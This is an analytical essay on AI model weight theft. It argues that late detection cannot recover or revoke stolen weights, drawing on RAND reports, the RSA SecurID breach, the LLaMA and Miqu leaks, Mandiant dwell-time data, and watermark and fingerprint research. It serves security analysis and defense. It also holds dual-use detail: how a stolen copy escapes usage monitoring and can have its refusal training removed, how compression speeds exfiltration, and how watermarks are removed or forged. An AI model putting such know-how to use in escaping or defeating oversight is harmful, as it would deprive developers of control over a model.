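# Why detecting AI model weight theft after the copy has left protects little

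## What weight theft is and when detection comes too late

AI model weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. A developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and the training software gradually adjusts the numbers. The final set holds nearly everything the model can do and is stored as very large tables in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has a complete set, knows how the numbers fit together and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

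Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of data out of its owner's systems. Concern about the exfiltration of weights centers on frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The reference work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), a US research organization, interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report covers prevention but not planning for the aftermath of a theft, so it leaves open what a developer or a government still gains by discovering a theft after the copy has left.

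### Why the files are enough

RAND focused on the weights, rather than the training data or the source code, because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model. According to figures RAND cited at the time, training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model.

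The architecture is the layout that the weights fit into. RAND considered it harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, many more employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weight files. RAND put the computing cost of running a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), but that figure is for 2024 models and is now out of date.

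Better evidence comes from developers who publish their weights on purpose. On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published the same day by the makers of the free software vLLM, gives the command that starts the model on a single server with eight high-end chips. Runpod, a company that rents out such servers, charges $71.92 an hour for one and estimates that it takes about an hour to go from an empty account to a working model. Another rental firm, Hyperstack, ran the model on 32 chips of an older type for $64 an hour. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the blogger Willison (2026) counted seven companies selling access on release day.

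Kimi K3 is also a capable model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that a further-trained version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The weights of that version have been public since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

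The comparison makes the thief's task look somewhat easier than it is. Moonshot published the architecture, and the vLLM engineers had prepared their software before the weights came out. Someone who steals a closed model has to write that software or steal it too, and it is hard to say how long writing it would take for an unfamiliar architecture. A single server also handles few users at once, and Runpod notes that Moonshot advises 64 or more chips for production use. A thief who wants to compete for millions of customers therefore has much more work to do than one who wants the model for a research team or a hacking unit. Either would spend little compared with the cost of training.

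The thief's copy also runs without supervision, because account bans and usage monitoring work only on the developer's own servers. The training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is carried over in the weights, but a thief can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". It contrasts the file with stolen research ideas, which are worth little to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to build on them.

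Distillation, in which a company trains a new model on another model's outputs, is a separate problem from weight theft because it copies capabilities without any weights leaving the developer's systems. US agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

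### How large the files are and where they sit

RAND considered the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, since a very large file is harder to move unnoticed. Leading models already took up terabytes in 2024 (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes), and Kimi K3 takes up 1,560.94 gigabytes in 96 files. But over a fast data-center connection, Runpod's customers can download all of Kimi K3 in 20 to 30 minutes when conditions are good. A thief may also be able to use a smaller copy. Runpod mentions a 594-gigabyte version, well under half the size of the original, that stores the weights less precisely. Compression that severe usually reduces quality somewhat, but the copy can still be usable.

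A company also cannot keep a model's weights locked away while using the model. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the servers that answer public customers, and the premises of outside organizations that run the model themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and interpretability research (studying a model's inner workings). A busy public service needs many copies at once, each loaded onto its own group of chips. According to Thiergart, some weights were still on researchers' laptops in May 2025. A thief needs only one copy, and RAND warned that a single less protected copy can defeat an otherwise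 thorough defense.

### The four stages of a theft

Weight theft has four stages: getting in, reaching the weights, copying them out, and using them. The thief gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password, a bribed employee or a planted device. (RAND's catalog of 38 attack methods includes the example of a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full remote control of a computer.) The thief then works toward a system that holds the weights, usually by expanding an account's access or finding a forgotten copy, and transfers about a terabyte to a machine they control. An employee with authorized access starts at the third stage, so there is no earlier suspicious activity to detect.

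| Stage | What the thief has | What an alarm at this stage can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An account or a machine inside the company | The defender can remove the intruder before the weights are within reach |
| Reaching the weights | The ability to read the files | The defender can cut off access and replace keys; no weights have left |
| Copying out | A growing part of the files | The defender can break the connection and leave the thief with an incomplete copy |
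| Use | A complete working model | The defender can investigate, close the way in and prepare for misuse; the thief keeps the model |

The stages differ greatly in length. RAND observed that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so defenders can have a long time to catch the thief during entry and the search for the weights. Copying may take less than an hour if nothing slows it down. This is why Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, which would still work after other defenses had failed.

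Detection is late when it comes after a complete, usable copy has reached the thief. The copy must be complete because a model works as a whole. Kimi K3, for example, passes data through 93 layers in sequence to produce each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page. A thief who is missing many of those layers has no working model, though the fragment may reveal the architecture. "Usable" excludes encrypted files without the key but includes a compressed copy that does what the thief wants. The copy has "reached the thief" when it is somewhere the defender cannot get at it. Thieves sometimes store stolen data on a rented server along the way, and a defender who gets that server frozen before anyone moves the files on has still caught the theft early.

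An alarm in the first three stages can help stop the theft only if someone understands it and acts before the transfer ends. A company might notice an intruder in March and clean up a few machines, but not learn until June that the weights were copied out in April.

### Three kinds of thief

What a late discovery is worth depends heavily on who has the copy.

When a leaker publishes a model's weights, the developer tends to find out quickly, along with everyone else, but by then strangers have downloaded the files. Catching the leaker does not remove those copies. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already been "irreversibly leaked", and cited the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

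Thieves are easier to pursue when they are insiders or companies within reach of the courts. They can be identified and located, have assets, and often want to earn money from the model, which is difficult to do without being noticed. Thiergart's example of an insider is a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design, though not model weights. A judge can order such a person to hand over or delete files, but it is less clear whether anyone can verify that no other copy exists.

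Late detection looks weakest against a state intelligence service, which doesn't need to publish or sell the model it steals. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from work inside the laboratory, above all from automated AI research, and a state could use a stolen model this way with hardly any outward sign. The theft may never be discovered. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even if the developer does discover the theft, it has no court that can hold the service to account.

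RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranks defenses by the attackers they can probably stop. SL1 holds off amateurs, and SL2 holds off most professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, the kind they can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 could plausibly thwart most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some said SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

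Companies have been a long way from SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. In passages reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic said its security standard should stop theft by criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and untargeted state programs, and that it expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024, but concluded in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that developers can use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Ordinary commercial defenses are therefore least able to keep out the thieves who are also least likely to be detected in time.

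### The claim

The claim to test is that late detection cannot restore the developer's control over who runs the model and for what purpose, though it may have other benefits. Restoring control would require recovering or destroying every copy outside the developer's hands, or making every such copy useless to its holder. The other benefits include identifying and punishing the thief, shutting the intruder out before the next model is stolen, and limiting the harm that people can do with the stolen one. The claim could hold even if these benefits were large. A theft that a developer discovered late and still reversed, with good evidence that no copy survived, would count against it.

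## Why a copied model cannot be recovered or revoked

Victims of computer crime sometimes get back what they lost, even when they notice only after the attacker has finished. Whether they can depends on what would undo the loss and who can do it.

| What the victim lost | What would reverse the loss | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Money wired to a criminal's bank account | Freezing the account and sending the money back | The banks |
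| Access to files that ransomware has encrypted | Restoring a backup or decrypting the files | The victim, if there is a backup; otherwise whoever has the key |
| A password or other login secret | Refusing to accept it any longer | The owner of the system that checks it |
| The secrecy of confidential data | Deleting every copy outside the owner's hands | Whoever holds the copies |
| Sole control of a model's weights | Deleting every copy outside the developer's hands | Whoever holds the copies |

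The last row may look odd, because a developer still has its own weights after a theft. But it is no longer the only one who can run the model, and it would gain nothing if the thief sent the files back.

### Money, locked files and passwords

Acting after a theft works most visibly in bank fraud. For example, a home buyer gets an email that seems to come from the title company and wires the purchase money to a criminal's account. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team has handled such cases since 2018. It sends the transfer details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved on, the team can ask the next bank. In 2025 the team made such requests in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*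 gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States. Together, the figures imply a rate of about 52% for transfers abroad.

Freezing works because money is in one place at a time. In August 2025, the full payment of more than $449,000 from some home buyers was still in the criminal's account when the team's request arrived. The bank put a hold on the money, so the criminal could no longer spend it.

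The 58% makes recovery look more successful than it is. It covers only the cases in which the team tried to freeze the money, and the banks still have to return what they froze. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses of all kinds to the FBI that year, about thirty times the frozen amount. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which a thief can hold without a bank. So even in fraud, victims can usually recover money only while it is still with a company that will cooperate.

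The remedies for ransomware don't help a developer whose weights a thief has copied, because they restore access and the developer never lost it. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key. A second copy of the files restores access, so the FBI recommends offline or off-site backups that nobody can alter or delete. A victim without a backup needs the key. The Record repeated a warning from officials that buying one is risky, partly because criminals write sloppy code and the key may not work. Police occasionally obtain keys themselves. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* describes how the British agency took over LockBit's systems in February 2024 and obtained more than 1,000 keys.

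Stolen secrets, the digital keys that people and programs use to log in, are more like stolen weights because the thief and the owner both have a copy. But the owner can make the thief's copy worthless. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, had to do this in October 2026 after criminals used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts and steal secrets. The company is revoking the compromised credentials, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

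*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, classed the attack as "LLMjacking", in which thieves steal access tokens for an AI service and resell the access. The victim pays for the computing, in some cases more than $100,000 in a single day. The service can end the theft by rejecting the tokens, because the model is still running on its machines. Rejecting tokens doesn't stop someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without one.

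### The RSA theft of 2011

The theft from RSA Security in March 2011 is a useful test because it resembles a weight theft in many ways. The intruders wanted a compact file that was the basis of the company's main product, and staff detected the intrusion while it was under way but too late to stop the theft. RSA was still able to repair most of the damage.

The product was SecurID, a small device that displays a changing number. Employees of banks, governments and weapons makers typed in the number when they logged in, to prove that they had the device. *The RSA SecurID Problem*, an analysis on a Columbia University website, explains how it works. Each device contains a clock, which gives the time T, and a secret number K, usually called the seed. Every 30 to 60 seconds, the device combines the two with a scrambling function H and displays the result, H(K, T). The customer's server, which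 has a database of every device's seed, does the same calculation and lets the user in if the results match and the user's PIN is correct. A well-designed H prevents an eavesdropper from working out K from the displayed number, but anyone who has K can produce the right number at any time without the device.

The intruders got into RSA's network with an email about recruitment plans. Gold (2011), in *RSA SecurID*, recounts that the attached spreadsheet exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and that the intruders collected files, moved them to a hacked server at a hosting company and then sent them to another machine. RSA was monitoring outgoing traffic and cut the connection in near real time, but some sensitive data had already left.

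Two former RSA executives described the company's breach on the podcast Malicious Life, which released the story in 2021 in partnership with *Wired* magazine. An employee noticed unusual outgoing data and immediately shut down production, which interrupted the transfer. It still took the company nearly three days to be certain what had left. By then its analysts were tracking everything the intruders did. According to the second part, *RSA Breach*, the analysts counted about eight people, who kept regular office hours and took predictable lunch breaks. The analysts had set a date for removing them when they discovered a second, much more skilled group, which had hacked the first.

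It is still disputed whether the thieves got usable seeds. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, wrote in June 2011 that information from the theft had been "an element of an attempted broader attack" on the defense company Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*. The security firm Sophos saw growing evidence that the seeds were no longer secret. Executives at another defense contractor, L-3, said attackers had used cloned SecurID devices, though eWeek reported that RSA was still investigating.

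Sam Curry, RSA's chief technology officer at the time, has since given a different account on the podcast. By his account, RSA had encrypted the stolen file, and when intruders came back five weeks later, the company assumed they wanted the missing half of it. In October it found evidence that they had come for the decryption key, and concluded that they had probably never been able to read what they took. This is hard to reconcile with Coviello's letter, unless the information used against Lockheed was something other than the seeds. The letter is better evidence that the intruders got something useful, because it was written at the time and contained an admission damaging to RSA.

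RSA could repair the damage without settling the matter. In early June it offered new devices to any customer who asked, including those it did not consider at risk (Ullrich, 2011, *RSA Offers to Replace Tokens*). Lockheed planned to replace all of its devices. Each new device has a new seed, and once the customer's server stops accepting the old seed, numbers calculated from it no longer grant access. RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on replacements and on monitoring transactions, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Computerworld reported that EMC kept another $81.3 million in reserve and expected to be substantially finished by the end of the year.

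RSA announced the theft on March 17 and made its general offer of replacements almost twelve weeks later, and the attack on Lockheed came in between. But replacement didn't require RSA to find the thieves or delete their file, because the stolen numbers were useless against any customer who had switched.

### Why weights cannot be replaced in the same way

Unlike a SecurID seed, which is useful only for passing a check that the customer runs, stolen weights let a thief compute the model's answers on their own machine. No server belonging to the developer takes part, so the developer can't change anything to make those answers wrong. It can retrain its own model and get different weights, but the stolen ones will work exactly as well as they did on the day of the theft. The developer may in time release a model so much better that the stolen one matters less, but it would have to do that for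 every theft, and the stolen model could still do everything it could do before.

Patching a software flaw disables a stolen hacking tool that exploits it, but no single patch can disable a stolen model, because the model as a whole doesn't depend on any one flaw.

A more promising idea is to find an equivalent of the bank, a third party that the thief needs, such as a company that rents out AI chips. This might work now and then against amateurs. If the company found a stolen model running on its servers, it could close the account and wipe the machines, and a careless thief with no other copy would lose the model. However, the company would have to recognize the weights among its customers' files, and the thief could make a spare copy in less than an hour. The thief could also buy the hardware, since a single server can run even Kimi K3, and a state has its own data centers. A bank transfer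 is easier to reverse because freezing the account takes the money away from the criminal, while closing a rental account removes only the copy on that company's servers.

### Stolen data and promises to delete it

The closest parallel to weight theft is data extortion, in which criminals copy confidential files and demand money for not publishing them. The victim still has the files and wants to restore their secrecy. It can buy only a promise that the criminals will delete their copies, and it cannot verify that they do.

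LockBit supplied software and infrastructure to other criminals, known as affiliates, who stole victims' data and then encrypted their systems. When the National Crime Agency took over LockBit's servers, police got a rare chance to check whether criminals keep their promises to delete stolen data once a victim pays. Some of the data on the servers belonged to victims who had paid, and the agency concluded that paying does not guarantee deletion. The finding doesn't show how often LockBit kept such data, but a victim who has paid can't tell whether its own was deleted.

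In the same operation, police could use the 1,000 keys to help victims unlock their files, but they could not undo the data theft. They seized LockBit's publishing site, the servers of its data-theft tool in three countries and 28 servers that belonged to affiliates, which is about as much as any police force could hope to do. The seizures made the stolen data harder to publish, but police could not be sure that no affiliate had a copy on another machine. Few developers could expect the authorities to get that far inside a weight thief's network, and fewer still if the thief worked for a government.

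In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French AI developer Mistral and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems were unaffected. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September somebody was selling code that looked a lot like the material from May. If Mistral was right that nobody had broken in again, the stolen code was apparently still for sale even though the company had known about the theft for four months.

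An extortion gang has some reason to keep its promise to delete stolen data, because future victims will pay only if they believe that payment works. A developer would not have that protection against a thief who took a model to use it, because the thief has no reason to delete the copy.

### Models that leaked in public

Several AI models have leaked, and their owners' experience fits the reasoning so far.

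NovelAI, a company that generates stories and pictures, suffered a breach on October 6, 2022. The breach is usually counted as a weight leak, although the encyclopedia article that iiab.live preserves mentions only source code. The company knew of it by November 12 at the latest, when its owner, Anlatan, sent Google a copyright complaint. The Hugging Face user ryuuusyutumodelleaked mentioned that complaint on a model's page there, in *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*. GitHub (2022), the main site for sharing code, posted another of the company's complaints on November 30. Before disabling anything, GitHub contacted the owners of the affected repositories so that they could make changes, and it told them how to object. By November 30, nearly eight weeks had passed since the breach, which is plenty of time for anyone interested to save the files.

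Meta gave its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied through an online form. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* describes how an anonymous user posted two versions of it, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, on the message board 4chan in 2023. The files were shared as a torrent, which means that people who download them also pass pieces to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page, beside the application form, to save bandwidth. A second proposal linked to another set of weights. Meta could hardly have missed this, but noticing did not help it undo the leak, which is one of those that RAND called irreversible.

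The third early leak was "Miqu", a Mistral model that an unknown user uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on January 28, 2024, according to TechBriefly (2024). Links to it then appeared on 4chan and X. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The copy was compressed and contained a watermark, a hidden signature that identifies where a copy comes from, but neither made it less useful to strangers. Users who tested it found that it equaled or beat Mistral's best openly released model in most tests and came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder. In a thread called *Ethical issue(s)* on the model's Hugging Face page, one user argued for keeping the files up because it was too late to recall them.

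The most recent confirmed case, the Fireworks break-in of October 2026, was less public. The company's first notice, on October 9, reported stolen secrets and no sign that any model data had leaked. A month later it added that the intruders had also reached "incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete" could mean that the thieves got only some of a model's files, which may not run, or that they got a model a customer had not finished training, which may run but perform less well than the final version. Either way, the models belonged to Fireworks's customers, who had to learn of the loss from their supplier. Fireworks could cancel the stolen secrets, but it had no way to cancel the models.

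Takedown requests can remove files from the sites where most people would look first, which may keep a leaked model out of ordinary commercial products. But they don't reach private computers, and they can fail to keep up with new copies even on a single cooperative site. When Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool Claude Code in 2026, people copied it more than 8,000 times on GitHub despite mass takedowns, according to The Decoder. A frontier model's weights are far larger than source code and much harder to repost, but LLaMA's weights still spread by torrent.

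### What public leaks cannot show about theft by a state

A spy agency has no need to publish a model it steals, so the public cases are a poor sample of the thefts that matter most and don't show how often states steal models in secret.

Meta and Mistral also had less at stake than the developer of a secret frontier model would, so they had little reason to take extreme measures. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with researchers, and Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". If a foreign intelligence service stole the most capable model in the world, the victim's government might be willing to break into the service's network and delete the files.

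In one way, the victim's government might find it easier to recover a model from a spy agency than from a torrent. A torrent leaves copies with thousands of strangers, whereas a spy agency would want to keep the model to itself and might have only a handful. But to reverse the theft, the government would have to find every copy, including any on a disk in a safe (all of Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard drive). It would also have to be sure it had missed none. In the LockBit case, police controlled the criminals' own systems and still could not be sure of that, and an intelligence service is likely to be more careful with its backups than a ransomware gang.

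The evidence is therefore stronger for public leaks than for secret thefts by states. LLaMA and Miqu show directly that nobody can recall a model once it is public. No public case shows whether a copy secretly stolen by a state can be recovered, so the conclusion that it cannot rests on how weights work and on how hard it is to prove that no copy remains. A successful deletion is conceivable, but a developer that learned of such a theft would be unwise to count on it.

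### An encrypted copy without its key

The one exception is an encrypted file stolen without its key. The thief cannot use it yet, so the owner can still prevent the loss after the file has left. While RSA's executives waited to learn what intruders had taken from the company, they hoped the intruders did not have the key, because the stolen file was worthless without it.

Encrypting the developer's own copy of the weights again with a new key is not enough, however, because the stolen file still opens with the old one. The developer has to keep the old key from getting out, which in practice means destroying every copy of it, including backups. It should also expect the thieves to come back for the key. By Curry's account, the people who robbed RSA did so after five weeks, and they failed only because the company's systems were still shut down.

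The exception may be narrow for weights. A model normally has to be decrypted before it can run, so the servers that run it hold either the key or the readable weights, and an intruder who could reach the encrypted file may have been able to reach those too. Confidential computing, which keeps data protected even while a chip is working on it, is an attempt to close this gap. The owner also has to find out whether the intruder got only the encrypted file or can read the weights. RSA took about seven months to decide that its key had probably been safe, and by then its customers had already replaced whatever they thought they needed to. A developer with the same doubt about its weights would have no replacement to offer and would have to assume that the thief can run the model.

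## How a completed theft comes to light

A developer may find traces of a completed theft in its logs, or someone outside the company may warn it. An intelligence service may come across the stolen model while spying on the thief. The model may also turn up in public, as LLaMA and Miqu did. How soon the theft comes to light depends a lot on whether the thief wants the victim to know.

### Why some thefts announce themselves

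Ransomware attackers want the victim to know about the attack, because victims pay only if they know their files are locked. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. Attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of ransomware cases, but in only 14% of all cases. Victims noticed the intrusion themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% the year before, and outsiders told them in the other 34%.

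Someone who steals weights to sell, publish or use for extortion will reveal the theft at some point, but a state that quietly uses the model gives no such signal.

In the spring of 2016, a CIA employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, on March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had the tools. According to the CIA's internal review, the *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), if the thief had passed the data to a hostile state that didn't publish it, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

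The investigators could not determine how much the employee took, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Nobody monitored what users did on the network, staff shared administrator passwords, and nothing effective stopped people from copying files to portable drives. Kimi K3, at about 1.6 terabytes, falls well inside the estimated range, so an AI developer with records this poor could not tell whether someone had taken a model of that size.

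The investigators had to infer what WikiLeaks had partly from what it published. They thought it probably lacked the folder of finished tools, because it was publishing older versions that were harder to use. The folder was also better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. After a secret theft by a state, investigators would have no publications to reason from.

The remark about a hostile state is a judgment about a hypothetical case, and the network involved had almost no monitoring. A careful AI developer should do better, but the CIA had more reason than most organizations to expect spies and still missed the theft.

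### What the developer's own logs can show

Mandiant measures dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for both cyber espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and are therefore insiders with real accounts.

The longest cases, which averaged 393 days, involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that lets intruders return to a network unnoticed. Intruders install it on equipment such as VPN gateways, which cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. Mandiant has also seen attackers copy a server's virtual disk from the underlying storage system without logging in to the server. A thief who took weights this way would leave no trace in that server's logs.

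A company that discovers a theft late may have already deleted the logs that recorded it. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard retention period. With 90 days of logs, a company that discovers an intruder after 393 days has no record of anything that left before day 303. Even in a typical espionage case of 122 days, the first 32 days are missing, including the break-in itself. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business, describes victims of such long intrusions as unable to see how the intruder got in or the full extent of the damage.

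Keeping logs longer helps, and Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. But skilled intruders delete logs and disguise changes to files, so the company also has to send its logs immediately to a separate system that the intruder can't reach. Mandiant warns that a victim without such evidence may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so, which for an AI developer means assuming that someone else has the weights.

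The 122 days run from an intruder's entry to the intruder's detection, so they are a poor estimate of how long a developer would take to discover a weight theft by spies. The delay could be shorter, because the copying may happen months after entry. If a spy enters on day 0, copies the weights on day 100 and gets caught on day 122, the developer is only 22 days late. The delay could also be longer, because a developer may notice an intruder long before it knows what the intruder took. And the figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered, which leaves out spies who are still inside or who left without a trace. This last problem is probably the most serious one for thefts by states, since the best operations are the most likely to be missing.

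### Warnings from outsiders and intelligence services

An outside warning can come from the police, a security company or a customer who has seen something odd. It helps most when the thief has made a mistake that is visible outside the victim's network, such as leaving stolen files on a rented server.

When a state steals a model in secret, another government that is spying on that state may be the only outsider able to detect the theft. It might intercept a message about the model or find the files on a computer it has hacked. But it might not tell the developer, because a warning can reveal how the government knows. The thief might then change its systems and cut off the government's access.

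Governments sometimes warn publicly that AI models are being copied. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA described distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, eSecurity Planet reported. But a company that distills a model has to send it huge numbers of questions, usually through the developer's own service, so the developer has records to check, whereas running stolen weights leaves no such records.

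### How a forensic watermark works

If someone gives the developer a suspicious file, a forensic watermark (a hidden signature like the one in Miqu) can show which of the developer's many copies the thief took. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested one such watermark in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

1. The developer writes a message of 128 bits (zeros and ones) that records the time and the place, for example the data center or server that holds this copy.
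2. Software pads the message with zeros and adds 64 check bits, which makes it possible to correct a limited number of errors later. With some further padding, the result is a string of 640 bits.
3. The software picks a random set of weights in one layer and changes each of them slightly. Every bit of the string affects every chosen weight. A table of random plus and minus signs, which the developer keeps, determines whether a given bit pushes a given weight up or down.
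4. The software adjusts the changes so that they are at right angles to the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would first move the weights. Fine-tuning should then mostly leave the mark alone.

In symbols, the change to weight number r is

Δw_r = γ (b_1 S_1r + b_2 S_2r + … + b_640 S_640r)

where each b is +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, each S is a sign from the table, and γ sets the strength of the mark.

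To read bit k, the developer multiplies each chosen weight by its sign for that bit and adds up the results. After the multiplication, the contributions of bit k are all positive or all negative, so they accumulate. The original weights and the other 639 bits have no consistent relation to the signs for bit k, so their contributions mostly cancel out. The bit is read as one if the total is positive and zero if it is negative.

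Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, where R is the number of chosen weights and σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. Each bit's R contributions then add up to 6σ√R, while the noise from the original weights is typically about σ√R. The signal is therefore about six times as strong as the noise, even though the change to each weight can be small if R is large.

Computing the mark for one layer took about 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, with the weights and data already loaded. After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the entire message.

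A developer could give every copy of a model its own mark and replace that mark regularly. A mark recovered from a stolen file would then show which server the file was copied from and roughly when. This would help investigators who don't know where to start, provided that the logs from that period still exist. It wouldn't identify the thief, since many people and programs may have had access to that server.

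### How far to trust the watermark

The experiment covered a single layer, and Brown and colleagues assume that others would behave similarly. The fine-tuning was also very light. The researchers expect thieves to compress a model heavily to get the files out faster. When the researchers repaired a small model after such compression, they trained it on 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the fine-tuning used. The experiment doesn't show whether the watermark would survive both the compression and the repair.

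They also did not test what happens when a thief tries to remove the mark. Yao, Song and Jin (2026), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, consider removal a general weakness of watermarks in weights. Several existing methods hold up well against fine-tuning but are at least partly vulnerable to a thief who overwrites the mark with a stronger one. Some are also vulnerable to forgery, in which the thief works backward from the unchanged weights to a key that seems to reveal the thief's own mark, and can then claim to be the owner.

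Yao and colleagues propose a defense against both attacks, in which the secret key also determines which weights carry the mark. They tested it mainly on image classifiers, but also on two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They assume that the thief has limited computing power, reasoning that anyone with plenty would train their own model. This is doubtful for a state, which may have the chips and still want a better model than it can make.

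More basically, the developer has to read the suspect weights to find the watermark. It can do so if someone publishes them or the police seize a disk that holds them. If the thief keeps the files in a guarded data center, the developer will never be able to read even a perfect watermark.

### Recognizing a model without a watermark

A developer that obtains the suspect weights can often recognize its model without any hidden mark, by comparing them with its own. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, developed a comparison method that classified every pair correctly on a standard benchmark. They also tried to defeat it by adding random noise to part of two models. When the noise was as strong as the weights, both models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, but the similarity measure was still above 99%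 of its maximum. So a thief who relied on noise would ruin the model before hiding its origin.

More careful disguises may work better. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that researchers have already defeated fingerprints that looked robust. (A fingerprint is a pattern a model has naturally, while a watermark is one the developer adds.) They built a free comparison tool and set it to give no verdict in doubtful cases, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy.

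If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the developer can compare only the two models' answers. This worked in June 2024, when users suspected that a model called Llama3-V was a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They asked it to read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions on oracle bones and checked its answers against the modern equivalents of the characters. An unrelated model would probably do badly on this test. Answers to ordinary questions are much weaker evidence because, as Zhang and Goldstein note, models of different origin often give nearly identical ones. Distillation makes a model's answers even more similar.

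Two more recent disputes depended on comparing weights. In all three cases the owner had already published the original model's weights, so the question was whether somebody had passed off another's work as their own, rather than whether anyone had broken in. The cases still show how hard it can be to settle an accusation even when both sets of files are available.

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely certain weights vary in each layer and plotted the results as a curve from the first layer to the last. The two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean the same shape. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The gap is suggestive, but some pairs within Alibaba's own Qwen family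 reached about 0.9, so it isn't clear how high a score must be to rule out coincidence.

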